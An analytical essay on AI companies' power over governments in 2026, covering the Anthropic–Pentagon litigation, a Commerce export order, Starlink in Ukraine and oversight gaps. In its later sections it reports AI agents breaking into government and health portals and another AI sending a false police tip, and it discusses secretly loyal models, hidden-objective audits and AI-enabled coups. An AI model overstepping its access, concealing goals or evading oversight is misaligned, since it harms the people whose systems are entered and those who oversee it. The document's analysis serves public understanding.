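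OpenAI relied more on controlling how the Pentagon would run the models. It would keep them in the cloud, run its own safety software alongside them, and have staff with security clearances monitor their use. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called this "safety theater". As a competitor, he had a motive to dismiss OpenAI's safeguards, but he was right that the contract added few legal limits at first. Within days, after criticism from users and some employees, OpenAI announced new wording that barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from brokers. Altman admitted that the original announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

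The wording OpenAI obtained on purchased data was roughly what Anthropic had reportedly been unable to get. One explanation is that the Pentagon cared less about the wording than about which company was asking and how publicly. Another is that the word "intentionally", together with the references to existing law, left the military enough flexibility. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right because OpenAI has not published the whole contract.

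### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it on 9 March in two courts, one for each law.

| | Section 3252 (enacted 2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to stop it working |
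| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the court thought Hegseth acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Lin had already suspended the government's measures on 26 March. Her August ruling struck down the designation under the older law, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the cut-offs by eight civilian agencies. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a hearing. The only official justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the result. In it he warned of hidden backdoors, but the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining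 argument was that it could not trust the company. The designation treated Anthropic as a suspected saboteur, yet the day after it was issued, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case, citing the "active military conflict" with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the court accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that motive was irrelevant under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a company manipulates its product when it shapes how the product behaves, and that Anthropic does this each time it trains a new Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*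 (2026) gives the fullest account of the opinion.

The judges disagreed less about the technology than it might seem. Lin found that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model that the military has already installed. Katsas did not need to dispute this because his concern was the next version, which the Pentagon will eventually have to adopt. The Pentagon tests each new model before approving it, and Lin complained that officials never explained why testing would not catch a problem. Tests do miss rare behaviour, so Katsas's concern is fair, but it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

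The rulings conflict more sharply over why Hegseth acted. His ultimatum came two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied the penalty to the contract term, which favours the D.C. Circuit's view. But Amodei had been arguing his case in public since January, and Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. The severity of the response also points towards punishment, because a buyer who dislikes a seller's terms normally buys from someone else and has no need to forbid thousands of other companies to deal with the seller. The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief for Anthropic, argues that the Pentagon wanted to punish a company that would not cooperate.

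Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She read the 2018 law as covering deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a contractor's open insistence on its terms. She also pointed out that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic must accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. At the start of December, one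 designation had been struck down and the other was in force. That one keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for the department, but it does not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers.

### The export-control order of June

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for anyone who was not an American national. Officials were reacting to a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic said other companies' models had the same weakness.

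The order was an "is-informed" letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* inferred at the time from reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had issued it. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can use such a letter to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter. The department has often used these letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking machines to particular Chinese customers. Commerce needs a vote by a committee that includes the Defense, State and Energy departments to add a foreign company to its public blacklist, the Entity List. An is-informed letter needs no such vote, so Commerce can act in a day and the other departments may learn of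 it afterwards.

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country. An online service does not normally know its customers' citizenship, and a corporate customer may have employees from dozens of countries, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

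Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models the next day.

Lawyers have several grounds for disputing whether the order was valid:

- The department had used is-informed letters against named buyers or destinations. Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in the world.
- A Claude user receives answers but never the model itself, which stays on a server. Commerce had long advised that letting foreigners use software remotely was generally not an export of the software.
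- The power concerns weapons of mass destruction. Whether a weakness in a chatbot's safeguards qualifies depends on what officials thought people could do with it, and they did not explain this publicly at the time.

A company has little chance of successfully challenging an export letter in court, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from most of the ordinary law on challenging government agencies. The main route left is a constitutional claim. This makes the letter a stronger tool for the government than the supply-chain designation, which had to survive court review.

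Observers also disagree about the government's motive. Some suspected that it was singling Anthropic out again, and Lin's later findings about February make that suspicion more reasonable. Just Security's explanation is that, without broader AI safety rules, the department could use only one-off private orders. The government's treatment of OpenAI fits this explanation better. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to an October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare*, which describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Trump's executive order that June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

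### Who should decide how armed forces use AI?

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Officers also need to know before an operation that their tools will work, and Katsas gave weight to Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during one. People who disagree with Hegseth can still accept this argument, because a supplier with different politics could use the same freedom to forbid the use of its model in defending Taiwan. That would be similar to Musk's decision about Crimea, and the people who admired Amodei's refusal would probably call it private rule.

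The best answer is that "all lawful uses" in practice leaves the decision to the executive branch's own lawyers rather than to voters. Those lawyers often work in secret, and courts seldom review their conclusions. Anthropic's terms also left the Pentagon free to do both forbidden things with other companies' software, so they gave Anthropic much less power than a veto over policy would.

Those who defend the supplier argue that anyone may decline to sell on terms they dislike, and that the government may buy elsewhere. Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. Lin also held that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. One precedent is Pfizer's decision in 2016 to block sales of its drugs to American states for use in executions, which nobody seriously claimed put the company in charge of the justice system.

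But Pfizer was the last of the approved manufacturers to refuse to supply drugs for executions. Once all of them had refused, several states could no longer carry out lethal injections reliably, and some turned to secret suppliers or other methods of execution. A seller's right to refuse is harmless when there are many other sellers, but when there are only three or four and they all refuse, their decision can have an effect much like a law. In February 2026 the Pentagon had no alternative to Claude on its classified networks. The supplier's defenders can reply that this was the Pentagon's fault, and Michael himself has called the department's reliance on a single model a mistake.

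The third view is that Congress should write the rules, because only a statute would bind every supplier and every future administration. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of autonomous weapons but did nothing to keep out Grok, the model from Musk's company. The Pentagon's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a defence secretary can rewrite it. On surveillance, the House passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it.

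That history is also the main objection to waiting for Congress. Legislators have known about data brokers for years, and a law drafted around the models of 2026 might fit those of 2028 badly. But Congress passes a defence bill every year and regularly uses it to restrict the Pentagon, and a short ban on two uses would be easier to keep up to date than a general AI law. Of the three answers, legislation has the best claim to legitimacy, and Anthropic and the Pentagon could both accept it, since each says it would follow the law. Until Congress acts, officials and executives will go on settling the matter through contracts negotiated mostly out of sight.

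### Are states still far stronger?

Stephen Walt, an international relations scholar at Harvard, answered Bremmer's technopolar thesis in *Foreign Policy* in 2021. He argued that technology companies were not about to displace states, because states still make laws, collect taxes and command armed forces, and companies depend on them for a secure place to do business. Others make the same point about AI. The two disputes of 2026 are a rough test of this argument, because in both a government used its power against a leading AI company.

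| What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Most of the eight civilian agencies ordered an end to their use of Claude | Hours after Trump's post |
| The Treasury removed Claude from its systems | One week |
| Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended for everyone | The day of the order |
| The Pentagon moved about 90% of its classified work to other models | More than six months |
| The Pentagon stopped using Claude | About seven months |

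The fast actions support Walt, because no company could take comparable action against a government. Anthropic's only defence was to sue, and when it won in San Francisco, it relied on a federal judge's order to federal agencies. It was not the state's equal, since it needed one part of the state to protect it from another.

The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic slowed its efforts to stop using the company's tools. Hegseth declared Anthropic a danger to national security and in the same post required it to keep serving the military for up to six months. Trump threatened criminal consequences if the company did not help. One defence official told Axios that removing Claude would be a "huge pain in the ass". In early March the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to make the change, a deadline that passed at the start of September. On 10 September Michael said that about a tenth of the classified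 work had still not moved, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reports that by early October the military had stopped using Anthropic's tools, including in Maven, the system that analyses intelligence data.

It is less clear whether the military lost anything besides time. Michael said that soldiers on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok far faster than either. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which builds Maven, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael was defending his own decision and Sankar was speaking about his own product, so neither is neutral. Still, nobody has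 produced evidence of an operation that failed because Claude was gone. Vincent quotes one official who can do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what takes four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the military's AI platform, which cannot run agents or connect to an inbox, so this is not evidence that the replacement models are worse.

The government's dependence on Anthropic was more obvious with Mythos. Seven weeks after Trump wrote that the government did not need or want Anthropic's technology, Amodei was at the White House discussing possible collaboration on the new model. Given seven months, the government could do without Claude as a general assistant, but it would not give up Mythos just to stick to its earlier position.

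Neither side got everything it wanted from the February dispute. The Pentagon wanted Claude without the two limits and never got it. Anthropic wanted to keep both its military customers and its limits, but kept only the limits. The government could exclude Anthropic much more easily than it could make the company cooperate. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, which might not have worked anyway, because government rules let a company turn down a priority order for something it doesn't normally supply. Even if a court had ordered Anthropic to comply, the same unwilling engineers would have been in charge of training the next model.

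Exclusion also hurt Anthropic less than it had feared. The company told Lin that it might lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers asked it what the measures meant for them. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation did cost it billions. Anthropic nevertheless held the largest public offering on record in November. But Lin's injunction had blocked the harshest measure, the ban on contractors, since March, so the offering doesn't prove that a company can withstand a hostile government. Nobody knows how Anthropic would have done if Amazon and Google, which sell to the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing power, had been forced to choose between the two.

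Walt is right about relative strength, but he treats the state as a single actor, which it wasn't in these cases. The White House courted a company that the Pentagon had blacklisted, and two federal courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had broken the law. A company can survive a quarrel with one department if others still need it. The Pentagon also replaced Claude with models from other private companies, not with one of its own. It is safer with several suppliers than with one, and its threats to punish any of them are now more credible. It would be in serious trouble only if they all refused the same thing, which looks unlikely at present. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports close working relations between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on contracts that *The Intercept* sued to obtain.

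### How China disciplines founders

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks worked like pawnshops and that regulators were stifling innovation. Within two weeks, the authorities stopped the share offering of his payments company, Ant Group, two days before trading was to begin. The offering would have raised about $34 billion, more than any before it. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant.

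Ma and Amodei both criticised officials in public and suffered for it soon afterwards, but Amodei had more recourse. He sued the government in two courts and kept giving interviews, and nine months after the blacklisting his company completed its own record share offering. Ma had no court that would have ruled against the party leadership. Chinese law also obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese developer could hardly write a ban on domestic surveillance into a government contract. Many leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so they can't withhold those models from the army once it has downloaded them.

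China therefore supports Walt's argument better. The party-state can ruin a founder whenever it chooses, but it still relies on people being willing to start companies, and disciplining founders did economic damage there too. Alibaba lost roughly three-quarters of its market value in the two years after Ma's speech, although a weak economy and American threats to delist Chinese companies from US exchanges contributed. Investment in Chinese start-ups fell. In February 2025, with Beijing looking to private companies for progress in AI, Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with entrepreneurs. Ma sat in the front row, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, also attended.

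### Should governments take over the companies?

Public ownership is the obvious remedy if the problem is private control of a strategic technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running a national AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could be trusted to command systems far more capable than people, or could protect them from foreign spies. Supporters can add that a public laboratory would answer to elected officials, would have no shareholders pressing it to release models early, and could not refuse a lawful order.

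A president probably could not take over an AI company without Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress. The US Constitution also requires the government to pay owners a fair price. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press, which is about a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. The government would get the models, and it would get the chips if it also dealt with the cloud companies that own most of them, but the researchers could resign. Many of the researchers are foreign nationals who could not easily get security clearances.

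A government can get much of the control that nationalisation would give it for less money. The Trump administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The June export order, the requests to delay releases and the testing before release all gave officials a say over privately owned models without the government buying anything. These measures are close to the gradual tightening that The Cairo Review predicted. One weakness is that nobody voted for them, which would not necessarily be true of outright nationalisation. A law to take over the companies would at least set out who runs them and who oversees those people, which a private letter from the Commerce Department does not do.

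The dispute over Claude also provides the strongest argument against public ownership. Anthropic's refusal forced the Pentagon to defend, in the press and in court, its position on buying Americans' data. A government laboratory would have followed the same instruction, and the public might never have heard about it. Supporters of nationalisation can reply that a free society should not depend on a contractor's conscience to find out what its army is doing, and that inspectors and congressional committees exist for this purpose. That is a good reply if the inspectors are independent, but Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, in his first week back in office.

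## What can go wrong if this influence is not examined, and who examines it now?

Inspectors general examine government departments, but no official has the same job when Anthropic decides which banks may use a hacking model, or when SpaceX decides where a Ukrainian drone gets a signal. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the people in charge had decided well.

### Commercial interest presented as national interest

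Executives who advise governments on AI usually sell products that the advice affects. This can do harm even when the executives are honest, because people easily believe that what suits their company also suits their country. Officials who depend on the company for technical knowledge are badly placed to tell the two interests apart. Huang, for example, told Americans that giving up the Chinese market, which would certainly have hurt Nvidia, would hurt the United States.

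Governments may not try very hard to separate them either. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that competition gives states a reason to rely on powerful companies instead of restraining them. The argument draws on the work of Susan Strange and of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Reis's example is the internet, which the United States preferred to leave in private hands and exploit, because American companies carried so much of the world's data that American agencies could watch the traffic. Reis offers this as theory and does not test it on AI.

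Self-interested advice can still be right, and rivals often expose each other's motives. Amodei publicly criticized the chip sales, so officials could weigh his argument against Huang's. Officials lose that check when the companies want the same thing. For example, all of them want governments to buy more AI, so no competitor gains by telling a minister that a project doesn't need AI.

### One person's decisions: Starlink in Ukraine

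An army can come to depend on a service that its operator can change within minutes from another continent. If one person has the final say over that service, that person can affect a battle without consulting a cabinet or an ally. Starlink is the best-documented case, and Musk made at least two such decisions in September 2022.

Accounts differ on why Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, lost their Starlink connection and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that Musk had told his engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been active and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to switch it on, according to Snopes (2023). Isaacson then conceded that he had mistakenly thought Musk set the policy on the night of the attack, in a statement that Fortune (2023) reprinted.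 The *Washington Post*'s correction, quoted in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*, differs slightly from Musk's version in saying that he disabled coverage near the coast before the attack. Witnesses told *Ukrainska Pravda* that the signal cut out during the attack, according to Euromaidan Press' *UP*.

In all these accounts, the drones had no signal because of Musk. The accounts differ on whether he declined to extend a service or cut one that was working. Cutting service in the middle of an operation is much closer to taking part in the war than declining to extend it, which any supplier may do.

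There is better evidence that Musk cut a working service near Kherson later that month. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters, in an investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal (2025), that Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones went dark and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav as a result. Ukraine later took the town.

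Reuters could not establish exactly when Musk gave the order or how long the outage lasted. One witness remembered several hours and another several days. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error. Musk's motive is also uncertain, though the three sources believed he feared Russian nuclear retaliation.

That fear is the best defence of what he did. Some senior American officials shared it, and the Biden administration withheld long-range missiles from Ukraine partly for the same reason. But a president who withholds missiles has intelligence agencies to advise him and must answer to Congress and the voters. When Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon during the outage, officials there could tell them very little.

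Control of the service has changed considerably since then. In mid-2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Ukraine's coverage. Ukrainian forces also use Starshield, a military version that the US government buys from SpaceX but that runs on the commercial Starlink satellites. Since February 2026, Starlink terminals in Ukraine have worked only if they are on a whitelist. Ukraine compiles the list and SpaceX blocks the terminals that aren't on it, according to *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026). The list keeps out fewer Russians than Ukraine had hoped, because a Russian agent registered more than 1,000 terminals. Ukraine asked Trump for permission to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

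The new arrangement broke down in October 2026, when Starshield equipment in Ukraine began to lose its connection above 100 miles per hour. This hampered the drones that Ukraine uses to intercept Russian ones. Accounts of who was responsible conflict. Most of them appear in Mollman's *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (2026) and a letter to Musk from members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026). Two others appear in Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, and CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network*.

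| Source of the account | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Musk | The US military, and ultimately the president |
| Defense Secretary Hegseth | SpaceX could have done it alone under its terms of service |
| Secretary of State Marco Rubio | Nobody at the White House; access is up to SpaceX |
| Trump | "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon" |
| Unnamed officials, to Reuters | Someone inside the White House, but not Trump |
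| Unnamed people, to CBS News | Musk |

One Republican senator thought it might have been a technical fault. SpaceX lifted the October restrictions before the end of the month, but on 12 November President Volodymyr Zelensky reported new ones along the whole front. SpaceX denied making any changes. A week later CNN reported that SpaceX executives and defence officials had privately told some lawmakers that the original decision came from the White House.

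Starshield was partly meant to end the military's reliance on one executive's judgement. It has given the US government a formal say, but when something goes wrong, SpaceX and the government can each blame the other.

### Mistakes that outsiders cannot catch

When an AI company makes a mistake, most of the evidence is usually on its own servers, so outsiders have to find the mistake by chance or wait for the company to find it and tell them. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company did not notice, and Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered it, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). In June another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government through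 a public mailbox on 10 September. It left the case off a list of incidents it published days later.

Görgen is a severe critic of the companies, but he takes these facts from news reports. OpenAI's employees also warned about security months before its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises *New York Times* reporting that managers ignored the warnings.

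A mistaken political judgement by an AI company may leave no traces outside the company, whereas a break-in at least leaves traces on the victim's system. If Anthropic blamed an influence campaign on the wrong government, the records that could prove the mistake would be Anthropic's own customer data. The accused government could only deny the accusation, which a guilty government would also do.

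American and British intelligence agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and a war followed. Official inquiries in both countries later obtained the intelligence files and published what had gone wrong. Nobody has held a comparable inquiry into an AI company's judgement about a foreign state. Defenders of the companies can fairly point out that governments make secret mistakes too, with worse results, and that AI companies sometimes publish embarrassing facts about themselves. Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia. It also used about 80 of the 261 pages of its share prospectus to describe risks, though securities law requires a company to list its risks.

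### Foreign publics without recourse

Ukraine depends on Starshield, but the contract is between SpaceX and the US government. Ukrainians can't vote for an American president, and their government has no obvious way to enforce a contract it didn't sign. Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks on Ukraine during the October restrictions, according to the senators, though nobody has shown how many got through as a result of interceptors losing their signal. Raufoglu reports in *Ukraine Still Awaiting US Answers On Starlink Restrictions As Lawmakers Demand Probe* that Ukraine's ambassador in Washington said neither the Pentagon nor SpaceX had given Kyiv any answers.

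American legislators took up Ukraine's complaint, partly for American reasons. The senators mentioned American staff in Kyiv who had struggled to reach their shelters during air raids. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), House members from Silicon Valley worried that foreign customers would stop trusting American technology. These are good reasons, but legislators acting on them will protect foreigners only when American and foreign interests coincide.

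Foreign governments have also had little part in writing the rules. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing a private standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would, among other things, define how companies report incidents. Görgen objects that the rest of the world is absent from these talks, including countries whose systems the agents have entered.

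The main answer to this complaint is that Starlink was worth having on almost any terms. Vadym Prystaiko, Ukraine's ambassador to Britain until 2023, said of it, "The whole state was preserved." Governments can also arrange alternatives. Poland pays for several satellite systems at once, and Taiwan is building its own. But in mid-2025 SpaceX had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit, while OneWeb, its closest rival, had about 650. Ukraine, in the middle of a war, could not spend ten years and a lot of money on a second supplier, as a country at peace can.

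### Could a lead of months become decisive?

In all these cases a government could still overrule the company if it tried hard enough. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes how that could stop being true. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, sets aside the separate danger that AI systems themselves escape human control. Her argument has five steps:

1. Defending against AI increasingly requires AI. Software developers already need it to find flaws before attackers do, and police forces and armies will come to need it as well.
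2. At present the leading companies are within a few months of one another, so a customer who distrusts one can use another.
3. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months will hold far more progress, and the leader's system may become much stronger than anyone else's.
4. Other companies' AI would then be too weak to protect anybody from the leader's. In Cotra's example, people would have to rely on Claude to defend them from Claude.
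5. The leader could sell its system to a government that then depended on it completely. If the system was secretly loyal to the chief executive, the state would in effect be employing double agents. The leader could also keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

To illustrate the third step, suppose a company is three months ahead when AI makes its research ten times faster. By the time the next company reaches the same point, the leader has made 3 × 10 = 30 months' worth of progress at the old speed. The rival then speeds up too, and on the same path it would take three months to reach the leader's current level. The lead is therefore decisive only if research keeps accelerating, or if the leader does something in those months that nobody can undo.

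The argument also depends on several assumptions that could be wrong:

- Research would have to speed up a great deal without running short of chips or waiting for slow experiments.
- Rivals would have to fail to close the gap by stealing the model, hiring its makers or training on its answers.
- The company would have to turn better software into physical power quickly, although weapons need factories, materials and testing.
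- The government would have to stand by while this happened.

The last assumption looks weakest. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off its two newest models within a day by sending a single letter. Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay, thought the government was more likely to partly or fully nationalise the companies, and warned that this would concentrate power too. But officials can step in only if they know what a company has built, and a company using its best model internally might not have told them.

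Cotra suggests two remedies. One would require companies to sell to anyone any model that they use internally, so that no company could keep a stronger system for itself. The other would require them to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly changing this. A third party would have to verify both. (Keeping several companies level with one another would also help, but Cotra thinks a tighter race would leave less time for safety work.)

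The first remedy, Cotra's rule, would have forbidden Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. The company would have had to sell the model to everyone, including attackers, or stop using it. An exception for dangerous models would solve this, but the most dangerous models would also give a company the most power.

The second remedy fits the danger better, though "the law" is less clear when governments disagree or when officials interpret it in secret. The remedy also needs auditors who can find a hidden loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. An auditor without that access would probably be of little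 use if a chief executive wanted to hide something.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, examined a related danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who has tried to seize a state has needed many people to help, or at least to stand aside. Soviet hardliners failed in August 1991 partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might no longer need anyone's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

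- A leader openly replaces people with AI systems that obey that leader and nobody else.
- Someone inside a developer gives a model a secret loyalty, and the armed forces or the civil service later adopt it. The model could pass the loyalty on to its successors if it helps to build them.
- A small group gets exclusive use of the strongest systems for planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons.

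Concern about AI-assisted coups extends to heads of government and military commanders as well as company leaders. Proposed remedies include auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several independent groups access to the strongest systems. Rules against helping a coup could also be written into developers' instructions to their models and into government contracts. The danger is still mostly a forecast, because armies consist mainly of people who can refuse an order. But it would be much easier to write such rules into contracts before governments depend on the systems.

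### The accord of 29 September

The White House's main answer to these worries is a document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump signed with six company leaders on 29 September 2026. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Huang for Nvidia. Musk signed for xAI, his AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. The companies agreed to take four steps:

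1. Adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. Give a team enough authority to stop models from breaking into other people's systems.
3. Hire an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work.
4. Set up a committee of the board to review the auditors' reports.

A company that ignores all four steps in the accord faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" without saying what they would be. Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the industry. Some of the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps, and the accord's text says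 it may make sense to turn them into law over time.

Görgen points out that no public authority receives the audit reports. Companies also hire and pay the auditors of their financial accounts, but investors can read the auditor's opinion, and since the Enron scandal a federally supervised board has inspected the auditors of listed companies. The accord has nothing similar, so a company's board could receive an alarming report, keep it private and do nothing.

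Three weeks later the administration sounded much firmer. After Anthropic disclosed the false tip to the Philadelphia police and some improper dealings with government websites, the White House said AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force, as saying, "This notification and remediation process is not optional." Congress had passed no general law requiring such reports, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused. Few companies would risk refusing, given what the Commerce Department had done to Anthropic in June.

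The accord and the October statement deal with what models do, and don't require executives to disclose which governments their company has favoured, what it has promised them, or what it has refused.

### Who checks what?

Most of the existing checks have the same gap. The table compares them.

| Check | Product safety | Dealings with governments |
|---|---|---|
| Boards and trusts | The accord gives boards a specific task | They may ask, but apparently have no specific duty to |
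| Shareholders | They can sue over misleading statements | They mostly care if the share price suffers |
| Staff | They can warn managers or leave | They can refuse the work |
| Courts | They hear claims from people who were harmed | They mainly hear companies' disputes with their own government |
| State laws | They require safety plans and incident reports | They have almost no role |
| Congress | It has passed no general law | It can investigate and withhold money |
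| The press | It reports leaks, often late | It reports leaks, often very late |

A board can ask about anything, including a contract with Abu Dhabi or a conversation with a president, but its members generally hear about such matters from the chief executive they are supposed to check. Directors who confront the chief executive may also lose, as OpenAI's did with Altman. Anthropic's trust is better protected from that kind of revolt, but there is no public evidence that its trustees have ever reviewed a decision about a foreign government.

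Ordinary shareholders have even less influence where founders hold the votes, though they do benefit from disclosure rules. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, a risk it might not otherwise have disclosed. Investors would have little reason to complain about a profitable deal that was bad for people in another country.

Staff have gone further than boards or shareholders in challenging work for governments. In 2018 Google withdrew from the Pentagon's Project Maven after its employees pressed it to, though the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. Reis attributes this kind of employee power to the shortage of skilled AI researchers, whom companies need to keep, but also notes signs that workers now resist military contracts less. Their bargaining power could also shrink as AI takes over more of their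 work, which is roughly what Davidson and colleagues fear will happen to soldiers.

Courts can act only when someone brings a case. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law over the attack on Hugging Face. The rulings in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon were about whether the government had treated the company lawfully. A foreigner harmed by a company's political decision would struggle to get a case heard, because the US Supreme Court has made it hard to sue American companies for harm abroad, for instance in a 2021 case about child labour on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast.

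Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. Unlike the accord, these laws have penalties, but they are about dangerous models. States could not easily extend them to foreign policy, because the Constitution leaves that to the federal government. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma's military rulers, because it conflicted with federal policy.

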